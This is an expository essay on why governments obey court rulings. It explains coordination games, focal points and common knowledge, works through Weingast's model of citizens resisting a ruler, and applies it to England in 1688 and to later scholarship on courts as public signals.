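# Court rulings as focal points for public resistance to rulers

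## Why a court that cannot enforce its rulings may still be obeyed

Governments often comply when a court rules that they have broken the law, even though judges have no soldiers or police of their own. Political scientists and legal scholars have offered several explanations, one of which concerns how the public responds. On this account, a ruling against the government is public, so citizens learn from it that the government has crossed a line and that everyone else has learned this too. A government that expects them to act together on that knowledge has a reason to obey. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, and in particular from a model that the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 1997.

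Here, "the ruler" means whoever the rules are meant to restrain, whether a king or an elected government, and a "transgression" is any act of the ruler's that takes from citizens something the rules protect. Why would a ruler who wants to commit a transgression stop because a judge objects?

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic statement of this puzzle in *The Federalist 78* (1788), part of a series urging New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. He defended letting federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour by emphasising how weak they were. The executive "holds the sword of the community", the legislature controls the money, and the judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". They depend on the executive even to carry out that judgment. This hardly matters when a court orders one neighbour to pay another, because a sheriff with no stake in the dispute can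 collect. But when the court rules against a president, the officials who would carry out the order answer to the president.

Hamilton concluded that the people had little to fear from judges alone, and that the other two branches could always overpower or intimidate judges. His remedy was secure tenure, which protects a judge from dismissal after an unwelcome ruling but does nothing to get the ruling carried out.

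The same essay argues for judicial review, the power of a court to declare a law or an official act void because it conflicts with the constitution. Hamilton reasoned that legislators hold a commission from the people, and that an agent's act is void if it violates the terms of the commission. He assigned the task of identifying such conflicts to judges because interpreting laws is already their job. Courts prefer the later of two conflicting statutes, but he argued that they should prefer the constitution to any statute that conflicts with it, since the constitution comes from a higher authority. He denied that this put judges above legislators, because both are subordinate to the people. The US Supreme Court went further in Cooper v. Aaron (1958). *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age*, a law-review article, recounts that the justices declared their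 readings of the constitution "the supreme law of the land" and binding on other officials who have sworn to uphold it. That is a claim about what officials ought to do, and an official who disagrees and commands troops needs some further reason to give way.

### Where a reason to obey might come from

Lawyers often treat judicial review as what makes a constitution binding. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, objected that if a constitution binds a president because courts enforce it, something must still make the president obey the courts. Levinson quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Thomas Hobbes had raised a similar doubt in 1651, writing that a sovereign who can repeal laws at will can free himself from any law that troubles him. James Madison, who did much to design the American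 constitution, feared that written rights would prove to be "parchment barriers". He told Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed the people as well as the government, nothing on paper would prevent the suspension of habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge examine the detention.

Levinson argues that a working constitution has to be in some sense self-enforcing, with or without judicial review. A rule is self-enforcing when the ruler follows it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. The ruler may detest the rule and still follow it because breaking it would leave them worse off.

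The legal scholar Josh Chafetz looked beyond self-interest. In a reply to Levinson, he argued that Levinson had overlooked political morality, and that at least some constitutional obedience comes from a felt obligation to abide by what the community has determined. This explanation rests on legitimacy. Habit is a related explanation, since officials who have always carried out judgments keep doing so without weighing the consequences each time. Legitimacy and habit together probably explain much everyday compliance. They are less help in explaining the hardest case, which is obedience by a ruler who feels no such obligation or believes that a higher one points the other way.

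Rulers may also benefit from courts that constrain them. A king who can cancel his debts whenever he likes will find few people willing to lend to him, so he may gain by accepting judges who would hold him to repayment. A politician who expects to lose office one day has a similar motive, because courts could protect him afterwards. As Hamilton remarked, no man can be sure that he will not be the victim tomorrow of the injustice he gains by today. These motives can explain why a ruler sets up courts and accepts many defeats in them. They are weaker when a single case matters more to the ruler than a reputation for keeping promises, or when the ruler never intends to leave office.

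The other branches of government may also push a president to obey. Madison hoped to give power to people whose interests would stay in line with the constitution, and a legislature can cut off funds or remove a president who ignores a judgment. The political scientist Keith Whittington, whom Levinson also quotes, holds that the Supreme Court's judgments have no force unless other powerful politicians accept that the judges' view takes priority. But their acceptance needs explaining as much as the president's does, and sometimes one party controls every branch.

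A ruler depends on the public for taxes, soldiers and, in a democracy, votes, and cannot govern if enough people withdraw their support together. Hamilton recognised that such coordination is difficult. In *The Federalist 28* (1787), he considered a single state whose rulers turn usurper. Its citizens would have to rush to arms "without concert, without system, without resource", and the usurpers, who still looked like the lawful authorities, could often crush the opposition before it grew. He expected a federal union to do better because the state legislatures would organise the resistance. They would detect a plot sooner than ordinary people could, they already had the public's confidence, and they could write to one another and agree on a plan. He gave courts no part in this scheme, and when he defended the judges five months later, he named only the executive as the source of force behind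 a judgment.

### Coordination games and focal points

Hamilton's citizens face what is now called a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. For example, few drivers care which side of the road they use, provided that everyone uses the same one. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?*, Michael Chwe (2015) describes millions of people who would each like to join a march, but only if a million others march too. They all march if they expect a crowd and all stay at home if they expect empty streets. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently while everyone else carries on as before. The country can move from one to the other without anyone changing their opinion of the government.

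This obstacle is different from free riding, where people leave protest to others and enjoy the results. Chwe recalls that most scholars of collective action focused on free riding when he was a graduate student in the late 1980s. The marchers in his example are willing to march but are waiting for one another.

People who cannot talk to each other can still settle on one outcome if each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he described puzzles he had tried on people he knew. In the best known, two people must meet in New York City on a given day, with no agreed place or time and no way to contact each other. More than half of his respondents chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

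A focal point need not be anyone's favourite option. People asked to name any positive number give answers such as 3, 7, 13 and 100. When people try to name the same number as everyone else, they most often choose 1, which stands out as the smallest. Being the only one of its kind greatly helps an option become a focal point. One of Schelling's maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones.

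Schelling described his sample as unscientific. In a 2005 interview, Aaron Steelman's *Thomas Schelling*, he explained that many of his first respondents were Yale students, who met their dates at Grand Central because all the trains went there. His later students almost never chose Grand Central. What counts as obvious therefore depends on who people are and what experiences they share, so a signal that works in one country or decade may fail in another.

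People will also converge on a focal point that suits some of them badly. Schelling imagined two parachutists who land apart, each with a map and a dislike of walking. If the map shows one obvious meeting place, whoever landed farther from it makes the longer walk, because going anywhere else means not meeting at all. Similarly, when citizens disagree about exactly where the limits on a ruler should lie, a second-best limit that everyone recognises may protect them better than an ideal one that nobody else will defend.

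Schelling applied his idea of focal points to politics, using the example of a riot. Members of a mob are safe only in numbers, so they have to know both when and where to act. A leader could tell them, but the authorities can identify and remove leaders. An "incident" can serve instead as a common signal, and anyone who acts on it can be confident that "he will not be acting alone". Scholars later proposed that a court's ruling could play the same role.

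### What everybody knows and what is common knowledge

An incident does this only if people see it and also see that others have seen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the distinction with a class whose instructor is going to be late. If every student has heard this privately, it is mutual knowledge, yet each student may believe that she is the only one who knows. Suppose somebody then says it out loud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge, because each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

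Suppose a ruler's agents close a newspaper, and a million citizens each receive an anonymous letter about it. Even if all of them are furious, none can tell whether their neighbors got a letter, so someone who would march with others stays home. If the same words are instead broadcast on a program that the whole country is known to watch, each citizen can count on the others having heard them. They still may not know whether the others are angry enough to march, but they have one less reason to stay home.

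There is some evidence that publicity matters in this way. Chwe reports that in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, the political scientist Eric Arias studied the effects of an audio soap opera opposing violence against women. It produced no significant change in attitude among people who listened at home on CD, but it did have an effect on those who heard it over the community loudspeaker or at a meeting. The theory predicts this difference, though the study covered only one programme in one village and concerned a social norm rather than defiance of a government.

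A political theory based on common knowledge may seem to require people to hold an endless series of thoughts about thoughts, which no human mind can do. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested whether people take a shortcut and treat any event in plain view as known to all. Participants watched videos in which, for instance, two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each from behind a bookshelf. Participants then judged whether one could credit the guards with beliefs about each other's beliefs nested eighteen deep. When the guards were in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent agreed that one could, compared with 17.5 per cent when each guard was hidden.

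People do seem to infer something like common knowledge from the fact that an event was public, without reasoning through each level of who knows what others know. The 17.5 per cent also matters, because the correct figure is zero. Some people assume that others know whatever they know, and a citizen who makes that mistake may go out into the street and find nobody there. Two guards in one room are also an easy case. A nation following the news is often more like the apartment residents in another of the paper's examples, who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the curtains.

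There is also a logical difficulty. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) starts from a 1990 result that, on the standard definition, a fact can become common knowledge only if everybody learns it at the same instant. If a message takes either one second or two to arrive, and the recipient does not know when it was sent, its content may never become common knowledge between sender and recipient. By this standard, even a handshake does not make a deal common knowledge. The paper proposes a looser definition, based on what each person knows when they send or receive the message, and shows that it can still support joint action, as when two generals in separate camps must each prepare in time for a shared attack at sundown. So people can, in principle, act together on news that takes a day or a week to spread. But the example assumes that the messenger is certain to arrive,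 so it does not carry over directly to citizens who might miss the news altogether.

If these conditions hold, and enough citizens would challenge a transgression together to defeat it, a ruler who foresees this joint resistance keeps the rule and nobody has to protest. If the ruler instead expects the citizens to wait for one another, the same people with the same opinions do not deter him or her. The explanation is hard to check because a country whose public is ready to act looks much like one whose ruler obeys the courts out of habit, until a ruler defies them.

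## Weingast's 1997 model of citizens who can stop a ruler only together

Before Weingast, other scholars had described a constitution as a solution to a coordination problem. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Why a Constitution?* (1989) that a constitution is not much like a contract, because a contract needs an outside enforcer and a nation has none. People keep to a constitution, he argued, because they expect others to and because moving everyone to a different arrangement at once is very hard. The political scientist Peter Ordeshook made a similar case in *Constitutional Stability* (1992).

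In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) cited both of them and added a complication. Unlike drivers settling on a side of the road, citizens often care a great deal where the limits on a ruler lie. A rule against seizing church land protects the church's members and may deny everyone else a tax cut. Weingast described policing rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries, which citizens find hard to resolve without some central direction. A ruler can exploit these asymmetries through divide and conquer, which means taking from one group and sharing the proceeds with another, the beneficiary, to buy its consent.

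### One round of the game

The game has three players: a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can leave both groups alone, attack both, or attack one and give the other a share of the gains. Each group sees the ruler's move and then decides whether to challenge it or acquiesce, without knowing the other's decision. A group loses something by challenging, whether or not the challenge works. An attack fails only if both groups challenge it.

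The economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, put numbers on these assumptions so that volunteers could play the game for money. A group that the ruler leaves alone ends the round with 8, and the ruler ends it with 6. An attack takes 6 from each victim but brings the ruler only 3, because half of what the ruler seizes goes to waste. Under divide and conquer the ruler passes 1 of those 3 to the beneficiary. A challenge costs 1. The main outcomes are then:

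| What the ruler does | Who challenges | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | Nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Attacks both | Nobody | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks both | A only | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks both | A and B | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Attacks A, pays B | Nobody | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Attacks A, pays B | A only | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Attacks A, pays B | B only | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Attacks A, pays B | A and B | 0 | 7 | 7 |

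The three players' payoffs total 22 if the ruler leaves both groups alone, 19 if divide and conquer succeeds and 16 if an attack on both succeeds. Joint resistance is the most wasteful outcome, with a total of 14, but it leaves the citizens far better off than letting the ruler rob both groups. Everyone does better if the ruler expects resistance and so never provokes it.

Suppose the ruler attacks both groups. Group A gets 2 if it acquiesces, whatever B does. If it challenges, it gets 7 when B joins in and 1 when B does not. If B joins with probability *p*, challenging gives A an average of 7*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 6*p*, which is more than 2 when *p* is above 1/6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts. It has two equilibria, one in which both groups challenge and one in which neither does.

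The threshold of 1/6 is the cost of a challenge (1) divided by what a successful challenge restores (6), so a ruler can raise it by making protest more dangerous. If a challenge cost 3, each group would need better than even odds that the other would join. Each group also needs more confidence in the others when success depends on more groups. If ten groups were all needed and each decided independently, a group would have to think each of the other nine about 82 per cent likely to act before the chance that all nine did so reached 1/6. Chwe's march of a million people is much closer to the ten-group case than to the two-group case, although a real march can usually succeed without a few of its marchers.

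The problem is different when the ruler divides and conquers by attacking A and paying B. B then gets 9 by acquiescing, whatever A does. If B challenges, it gets 8 when A acquiesces and 7 when A joins in, because a successful challenge also loses B the bribe. B therefore never challenges. A can work this out and acquiesces too, since it gets 2 by acquiescing and only 1 by challenging alone. The ruler gets 8 instead of 6.

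In a single round, therefore, the ruler always commits some transgression, and restraint is never an equilibrium even though it yields the largest total payoff. A ruler who expects neither group to resist attacks both and gets 12. A ruler who sees more than a one-in-three chance that attacking both will provoke joint resistance does better with divide and conquer, because a less than two-thirds chance of 12 is worth less than a certain 8.

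Common knowledge does not change this. B knows that the ruler has robbed A, and knows that A knows it, but B has a share of the money. A promise of support from B would not help either, because A has no reason to believe it. Cason and Mui point out that talk between the groups should make no difference in a single round if each cares only about its own payoff. A court that announced to the whole country that the ruler had wronged A would face the same problem.

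The "if" in that argument matters because some people will accept a loss to stop a wrong done to somebody else, and beneficiaries in laboratory versions of the game do sometimes challenge the ruler. A ruler who expects both groups to resist divide and conquer more than a quarter of the time does better to leave them alone, because a less than three-quarters chance of 8 is worth less than a certain 6. Deterrence therefore requires a fair number of principled beneficiaries, though not all of them need to be, and a victim who trusts them enough to join in.

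### What repetition changes

Weingast's own answer relied on repeated interaction rather than principles. Rulers and citizens usually deal with each other for years, and a group that benefits from a transgression may foresee that the ruler could attack it next. Cason and Mui set out strategies that use this worry to deter the ruler. Each group challenges any transgression, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done the same. If a group ever acquiesces, the other never challenges a transgression again. The ruler leaves both groups alone as long as neither has acquiesced, and attacks both in every round once either has. Game theorists call these trigger strategies because a single lapse permanently changes behaviour.

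If the ruler breaks the pattern and offers B a share of A's property, B loses both the share, *s*, and the cost of a challenge, *c*, by challenging. It gets 7 in this round instead of 9. But the challenge stops the ruler from transgressing against B from the next round onwards, so B gets 8 instead of 2 in every later round, a gain of *L* = 6.

How much B values those later rounds depends on its patience, which economists express as a discount factor, δ. This is the value today of one unit that arrives next round. A group with a δ of 0.9 would accept 90 pence now in place of a pound next round, and a group with a δ of 0.25 would accept 25 pence. A gain of *L* in every round from the next one onwards is worth δ*L*/(1 − δ) today. B challenges if this is at least as large as what it gives up now, *s* + *c*. Rearranging gives

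δ ≥ (*s* + *c*) / (*s* + *c* + *L*).

With a share of 1, a cost of 1 and a loss of 6, the right-hand side is 2/8, which matches the 1/4 that Cason and Mui report. B needs very little patience to meet this threshold. Even a ruler who handed B all 3 units of the proceeds, and so gained nothing from the attack, would raise it only to 0.4. Severe repression has more effect. If B's share were 1 but a challenge cost 5 instead of 1, B would need a discount factor of at least 1/2.

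If all three players follow these strategies, the ruler never transgresses and the groups never need to challenge. Once a punishment has begun, each player also has an interest in carrying it out. If A expects B to acquiesce from now on, A gets 2 by acquiescing and only 1 by challenging alone, so its threat to stop supporting B is believable.

Carrying out that threat would also hurt A, because A punishes B's disloyalty by letting the ruler rob both groups forever. After a lapse, both would be better off agreeing to forget it and start again, and groups that can talk to each other would be tempted to do so. If B expects to be forgiven, it has less to fear from taking the bribe. Real alliances do forgive lapses, so the incentive to resist is probably weaker than the formula implies.

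The formula also depends on *L*, the assumption that B will suffer later if it acquiesces now, which a beneficiary may have good reason to doubt. Suppose B expects that if it accepts a bribe today, it will either become the ruler's permanent victim, with probability *q* and a payoff of 2 in each round, or remain the beneficiary for good, with a payoff of 9. Resistance would bring 8. B then gains from resistance in later rounds only if 7*q* − 1 is positive, so *q* must be above one in seven. Below that, B will not challenge the ruler however patient it is, and greater patience only makes acquiescence more attractive. A large ethnic majority whose ruler persecutes a small minority may well think, perhaps correctly, that its own risk is lower than one in seven.

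Repetition permits good behaviour but does not guarantee it, because permanent divide and conquer is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the ruler attacks A in every round regardless of what has happened before, and both groups acquiesce, A gains nothing by challenging alone and B gains nothing by challenging at all. The same country, with the same people and the same patience, could settle into either pattern.

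Weingast had looked at how repetition lets groups reward and punish each other. Cason and Mui add that the ruler can also remember past rounds and punish a beneficiary that refuses the bribe. Suppose that B disapproves of the ruler's treatment of A and would give up its share to stop it. If B challenges, the ruler makes B the victim in the next round and offers A the share. B is safe only if A has the same scruples and challenges too, after which the ruler gives up. If A is purely selfish, B loses its share and remains the victim permanently. A principled beneficiary will therefore challenge only if it is patient enough and thinks the other group is likely to be principled too.

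A historian would find no transgressions or resistance under trigger strategies, but would find a period of attacks and open resistance if the ruler tested the groups first. After that period, the ruler would show restraint if the groups had held together and would keep exploiting them if they had not.

Weingast argued that a country could reach the better pattern through an agreement, such as a constitution or a pact between rival elites, that specifies in advance which acts count as transgressions. The trigger strategies work only if A and B agree on who did what. If the ruler closes a newspaper and A calls it censorship while B calls it the enforcement of tax law, A will see B's silence as a betrayal and B will think it has done nothing wrong. A written rule that both groups have accepted makes such disagreements less likely.

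Courts are not players in this game. The abstract of the 1997 paper is about political officials and citizens and does not mention judges. Weingast examined the Supreme Court's role in constitutional survival in later work with Sonia Mittal. A court could still affect the outcome, however. When the ruler attacks both groups, a ruling could raise each group's estimate of *p* above the threshold. When the ruler divides and conquers, a ruling could settle whether the act was a transgression, so a beneficiary who acquiesced would know that the victim would hold it to account. This would influence only a beneficiary that has something to fear in the future.

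### England in 1688

In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) restated the model with a sovereign and two citizens and described how constitutions often form out of crises. England's Glorious Revolution is a main example in both this paper and the 1997 one. In November 1688 William of Orange, a Dutch leader married to King James II's Protestant daughter Mary, landed in England with an army. James's support collapsed and he fled to France. Early in 1689 an assembly of lords and commoners offered the throne to William and Mary and presented them with a Declaration of Rights, which listed James's offences and the powers that no monarch could lawfully claim.

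In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) had attributed the success of this settlement to its institutions. Parliament represented the owners of wealth, so its larger role made it much harder for the king to go back on his promises, and private property became more secure. As evidence they pointed to the capital markets, where the Stuart kings had been unable to raise money systematically for most of the century. They conceded that their account had strong elements of "Whig" history, since it concentrated on the problems that the winners had wanted to solve. It also left open why a king would respect Parliament, which Weingast tried to explain with his 1997 model.

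In Weingast's application, the two political parties, the Whigs and the Tories, are groups A and B. In the early 1680s Charles II drove Whigs out of the town governments that controlled many seats in Parliament, and the Tories, who gained from this, went along with it. James II inherited the Tories' support in 1685 but lost it by removing Tories from office as well, promoting Catholics and claiming that he could suspend Acts of Parliament on his own authority. Because he was now attacking both parties, they joined forces against him, and in the Declaration of Rights they wrote down limits that both had reason to defend in future.

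The story fits the game well, but it covers only the easier case, in which the ruler attacks both groups. James got into trouble when he stopped dividing his opponents and attacked them all, and the Tories then needed no long view of the future to see that they should resist. Their change of side does not show that a group will refuse a bribe to tolerate attacks on the other. The later record offers little support for that either. After 1714 the first two Hanoverian kings kept Tories out of high office for more than forty years, and the Whigs who held those offices did not insist on letting them back in. Losing office is a milder injury than losing one's property or vote, so this may not count as a transgression in the model's sense, but the trigger strategies, read strictly, imply more solidarity than the Whigs showed.

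A court case in the summer of 1688 offers a better example of a beneficiary who thought ahead. James had issued a Declaration of Indulgence suspending the laws against Catholics and against Protestant dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. In the spring he ordered the clergy to read it aloud in church. The Archbishop of Canterbury and six other bishops petitioned him to withdraw the order, arguing that Parliament had repeatedly declared the power to suspend laws illegal. Printed copies of the petition were on the streets of London that night, and most of the clergy then left the Declaration unread. James prosecuted the seven for seditious libel.

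The dissenters stood to gain from the king's policy, and some of them thanked him for it. But a group of dissenting ministers visited the bishops in the Tower of London, where they were awaiting trial. The Marquess of Halifax had given dissenters a reason to support the bishops the year before, in *A Letter to a Dissenter* (1687). He warned them that the court party meant them to be "hugged now, only that you may be the better squeezed at another time". Beneficiaries in the repeated version of Weingast's game make the same calculation, weighing what they gain from the ruler now against the risk that he will turn on them later.

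On 29 June the four judges disagreed in open court about whether the petition was a libel, and the next morning the jury acquitted the bishops. Londoners lit bonfires, and soldiers in the king's camp on Hounslow Heath cheered when the news arrived. The celebrations let people in the city see that others had also heard the verdict and were pleased with it.

The verdict was at most one cause of James's fall. William had told English contacts in the spring that he would come if leading men invited him, and seven of them signed the invitation on the day of the acquittal, after weeks of secret discussion. The birth of James's son on 10 June gave them another motive, since the boy would grow up Catholic and had displaced Mary as heir. The crowds celebrated the verdict but did not rise. James dismissed the two judges who had favoured the bishops and kept to his policy until the autumn, when he realised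 that a Dutch invasion was coming and began to make concessions. But the trial probably showed James's opponents how isolated he had become. It also influenced the Declaration of Rights, which states that subjects have a right to petition the king and that prosecuting them for it is illegal.

### Did coordination explain the Revolution at all?

In *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government*, Narizny (2019) challenges Weingast's use of 1688. Narizny argues that the Revolution resulted from a long structural change, the rise of capitalist farming, rather than from rival elites solving a coordination problem by clever design, and that it was neither innovative nor a compromise. Elites who live on royal favours have reason to protect the king who grants them, while those who earn their income independently of the state want equal rights under the law, open markets and the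 freedom to form broad coalitions against privilege. As the second group grew, so did support for representative government. Narizny tests the argument by examining who sided with the Crown and who with Parliament when the English Civil War broke out in 1642.

If this is right, the change in England was in the citizens' payoffs, and they needed a focal point less than Weingast supposed. But allegiances in 1642 show at most which people wanted limits on the king, not why the political class tolerated Charles II's purges in the early 1680s and abandoned James a few years later. Farming changed little in that time, but the king's choice of victims did change, so Weingast's account explains the timing better. Narizny's account deals with the existence of groups that are strong enough to defeat a ruler and would gain from doing so, which Weingast's model takes for granted. Without such groups,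 a king could do as he liked even under an admirable constitution.

More recent evidence about the politicians themselves supports each side in part. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, used data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to trace how elite coalitions formed and broke apart over the issues that had caused the Civil War and the later crises. Koyama concludes that the Revolution, together with the settlement after 1702, did less to secure property rights than to establish a solid coalition of elites with fairly settled views. On those issues the Whigs and most of the Tories differed only slightly. Weingast's model requires a lasting coalition. But if its members had come to agree on nearly everything that mattered, a written declaration had little asymmetry left to overcome.

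The model also assumes that a joint challenge succeeds. Greif and Rubin, in *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*, point out that Parliament had no army during the Glorious Revolution and could not credibly threaten to create one. William supplied the army. This is a problem for any account in which Parliament imposed its terms by force, and it makes 1688 a poor example of citizens defeating a ruler unaided. It is less of a problem for the idea that rulers depend on other people's support. James had a large army, but he lost his nerve and was overthrown without a major battle, partly because some of its senior officers defected to William.

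Scholars also disagree about the results of the Revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, summarises the objections to North and Weingast's account: the most important reforms had come gradually before 1688, and neither the interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. Cox still defends the Revolution as a turning point, but because of different constitutional reforms. This dispute is secondary for the coordination model, because a king could respect the limits his subjects were ready to defend without interest rates changing quickly.

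Another way to improve the model is to drop the assumption that the two groups are equally dangerous to the ruler. *The political power of civil society* (Desierto and Koyama, 2026) divides the population into political actors, who can replace the ruler by defecting to a challenger, and ordinary citizens, who can only protest. In a democracy most adults are political actors, because they can vote. In an autocracy there may be only a few, such as the members of a ruling family or party.

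In this model, the ruler stays in power by keeping a coalition of political actors loyal with private payments, matching whatever a challenger offers them. Protest makes these payments more expensive, and a member of the coalition may defect if they become expensive enough. People protest more readily when many others are protesting, as in the stag hunt, and when they belong to a large group whose members can support them. An organisation of only ordinary citizens is the least effective at forcing change, because a ruler with enough money can absorb the cost of its protests. An organisation of only political actors does somewhat better, although a rich ruler can buy them off. Large organisations that include both are the most effective, because protest by some members influences others who are in a position to defect.

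Desierto and Koyama apply this to 1688 and argue that organised political parties with wide popular support were crucial to the peaceful transfer of power. They find the same pattern in the Philippines, where the Catholic Church had members both in the streets and among the powerful, and where protests against Ferdinand Marcos ended in large-scale defections. The Arab Spring protests gained momentum quickly but did not produce such defections, and they achieved no lasting change. Desierto and Koyama chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases are a weak test of it. They suggest, however, that it matters a great deal who groups A and B are in Weingast's game, and that a ruler may be able to withstand a public signal that reaches millions of people if the ruler does not need the support of any of them.

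## How courts were added to the model, 2000–2012

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens but no judge. Over the next fifteen years, several scholars worked out what a judge could add to it. The first was the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who wrote about drivers, smokers and landlords rather than rulers in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). He objected that economists nearly always explain the effects of law by its penalties. He argued that law also changes behaviour by making one of several possible outcomes stand out, and that it could do so even without penalties.

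For example, if a country had no convention about which side of the road to drive on, its government could announce that drivers should keep left. Even if everyone knew that the government never enforced its announcements, each driver would then have a reason to expect the others to keep left.

Experiments suggest that very little can shift expectations in this way. In one that McAdams cites, pairs of players tried to choose the same one of three equally good options. They succeeded 40 per cent of the time when left to themselves and 98 per cent when the experimenters recommended an option. In another, one randomly chosen member of a group of four could tell the others what he might do, which raised coordination from 17.8 to 78.9 per cent. Neither experiment involved law, and McAdams called their support for his theory indirect and speculative.

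In most legal disputes, unlike the choice of which side of the road to drive on, the parties want different outcomes. McAdams treated these disputes as a game in which each side can insist or give way. If both insist, they fight and each gets −2. If both give way, each gets 1. If only one insists, that side gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a party does better by insisting only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to give way. A judge who finds for one side can change both parties' estimates at once. The winner expects the loser to give way, and the loser does so because the winner now seems sure to insist. McAdams compared the judge to a bystander who steps into a jammed junction and starts directing traffic. Drivers follow the bystander's signals, even though the bystander has no official authority, because otherwise they will stay stuck or crash.

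McAdams's clearest historical example is medieval Iceland, which for several hundred years had courts but no officials to carry out their judgments. The winner of a case had to enforce the judgment with the help of relatives. McAdams quotes Richard Posner, who summarized research by the historian William Miller as showing that a judgment made it easier for the winner to rally allies and for the loser's potential allies to excuse themselves. This example is closer to the problem of restraining a ruler than the traffic examples are, because the judgment mainly influenced third parties who were deciding whom to support.

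McAdams gave three reasons why law often draws attention to an outcome better than a newspaper or a bishop could. Law tends to be well publicised, and it stands out as the only official statement among many private ones. Judges and legislators may also gain a reputation for being followed. Once people notice that others tend to act as judges announce, they have more reason to listen to the next announcement and to expect others to listen. None of this requires people to think that the court is wise or fair, although a reputation for fairness would help it stand out.

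### The court as an alarm and as a signal

In 2009 the legal scholar David Law used similar reasoning to explain why governments obey constitutional courts. Like Hamilton, he described the government as the people's agent. The people may fail to keep it within the powers they gave it because they don't know what it has done or, if they do, because they can't act together. Law argued that judicial review helps with both problems.

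Law compared courts to a fire alarm when explaining how they help with the first obstacle. Citizens cannot read every decree and check it against the constitution, but they can rely on the people a decree harms to bring a case, and on judges to examine it. How much they learn from a ruling depends on how the court rules in other cases. Suppose citizens think a disputed decree is 30 per cent likely to be unlawful, and the court condemns nine in ten unlawful decrees and one in ten lawful ones. A ruling against the decree should raise their estimate to 79 per cent. If the court still condemned nine in ten unlawful decrees but also eight in ten lawful ones, because its judges opposed the government on everything, the same ruling should raise the estimate only to 33 per cent.

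A court that sometimes rules for the government can also prevent public resistance based on a mistaken belief that the government broke the rules. One way courts stabilize a regime, according to *Can Courts Be Bulwarks of Democracy?* (Staton, Reenock and Holsinger 2022), is by helping leaders show credibly why they chose a policy that looked like a breach. A ruler who intends to break the rules has reason to first stop the courts from exposing the violation. *Overruling the Executive*, a later article on judicial resistance to democratic erosion, argues that a democracy is more likely to survive if the executive does not quickly capture the highest courts before turning on other institutions.

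The second obstacle remains even when everybody knows what has happened. If soldiers openly close a newspaper, a ruling adds little to what people already know. Law argued that the ruling could still matter as a highly public signal that lets people expect others to act, and that governments obey courts because they fear the public that a ruling could mobilise.

### What a ruling changes, and what it leaves alone

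The two-group game can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the ruler has attacked both groups, and each will challenge only if it thinks the chance of the other joining is above 1/6. At first each puts that chance at 1/10. Challenging would bring an average payoff of 1.6, less than the 2 from acquiescing, so both acquiesce and the ruler keeps 12. A court then rules publicly that the attack was unlawful, and each group raises its estimate to 1/2, though its opinion of the ruler need not change. Challenging now brings an average of 4, so both groups challenge, the attack fails and the ruler gets 0. A ruler who foresees this and can still call off the attack when the court rules will obey the judgment and get 6.

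A ruling, however it is worded, raises the estimates from 1/10 to 1/2 only if group A thinks that B treats rulings as a cue to act, and B thinks the same of A. If each believes that nobody pays attention to judges, both estimates stay at 1/10 and the ruling has no effect, which is also an equilibrium. McAdams made the related point that if all drivers already keep right, an unenforced announcement telling them to keep left will probably fail. A ruling is similarly likely to fail where the public has long ignored its courts.

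When many groups must act together, a ruling can coordinate them better than private persuasion can. Suppose ten groups must all act, and one of them judges each of the other nine to be 50 per cent likely to do so. If the nine decide independently, the chance that all of them act is 1 in 512. If they all watch the same ruling, and there is an even chance that everyone will accept it as the cue to act, each is still 50 per cent likely to act, but the chance that all nine do is 1 in 2, well above the threshold.

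Repression can cancel the effect by raising the threshold. If a challenge subtracted 3 from a group's payoff, the same ruling would leave each group exactly undecided. McAdams similarly warned that a mid-air collision is so terrible that pilots might not rely on merely recommended signals, and might take extravagant precautions or refuse to fly. He thought penalties might be necessary in such cases. Citizens who expect soldiers to fire on a small crowd, but not on a huge one, have similar reasons for caution.

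In a single round, a ruling has no such effect on a beneficiary, who does better by acquiescing whatever the victim does. If the ruler has robbed A and paid B, a ruling that raised B's estimate of the chance of A's support from 1/10 to 1/2 would lower B's expected payoff for challenging from 7.9 to 7.5, compared with 9 for acquiescing. A signal can help people settle on one of the equilibria a game already has, but it cannot make joint resistance an equilibrium when one group does better by staying out whatever the other does. McAdams recognised this limit in property disputes, where an exceptionally fierce fighter who gains from a fight however the other side behaves will stop only because of a penalty, not because a judge has made some other outcome stand out.

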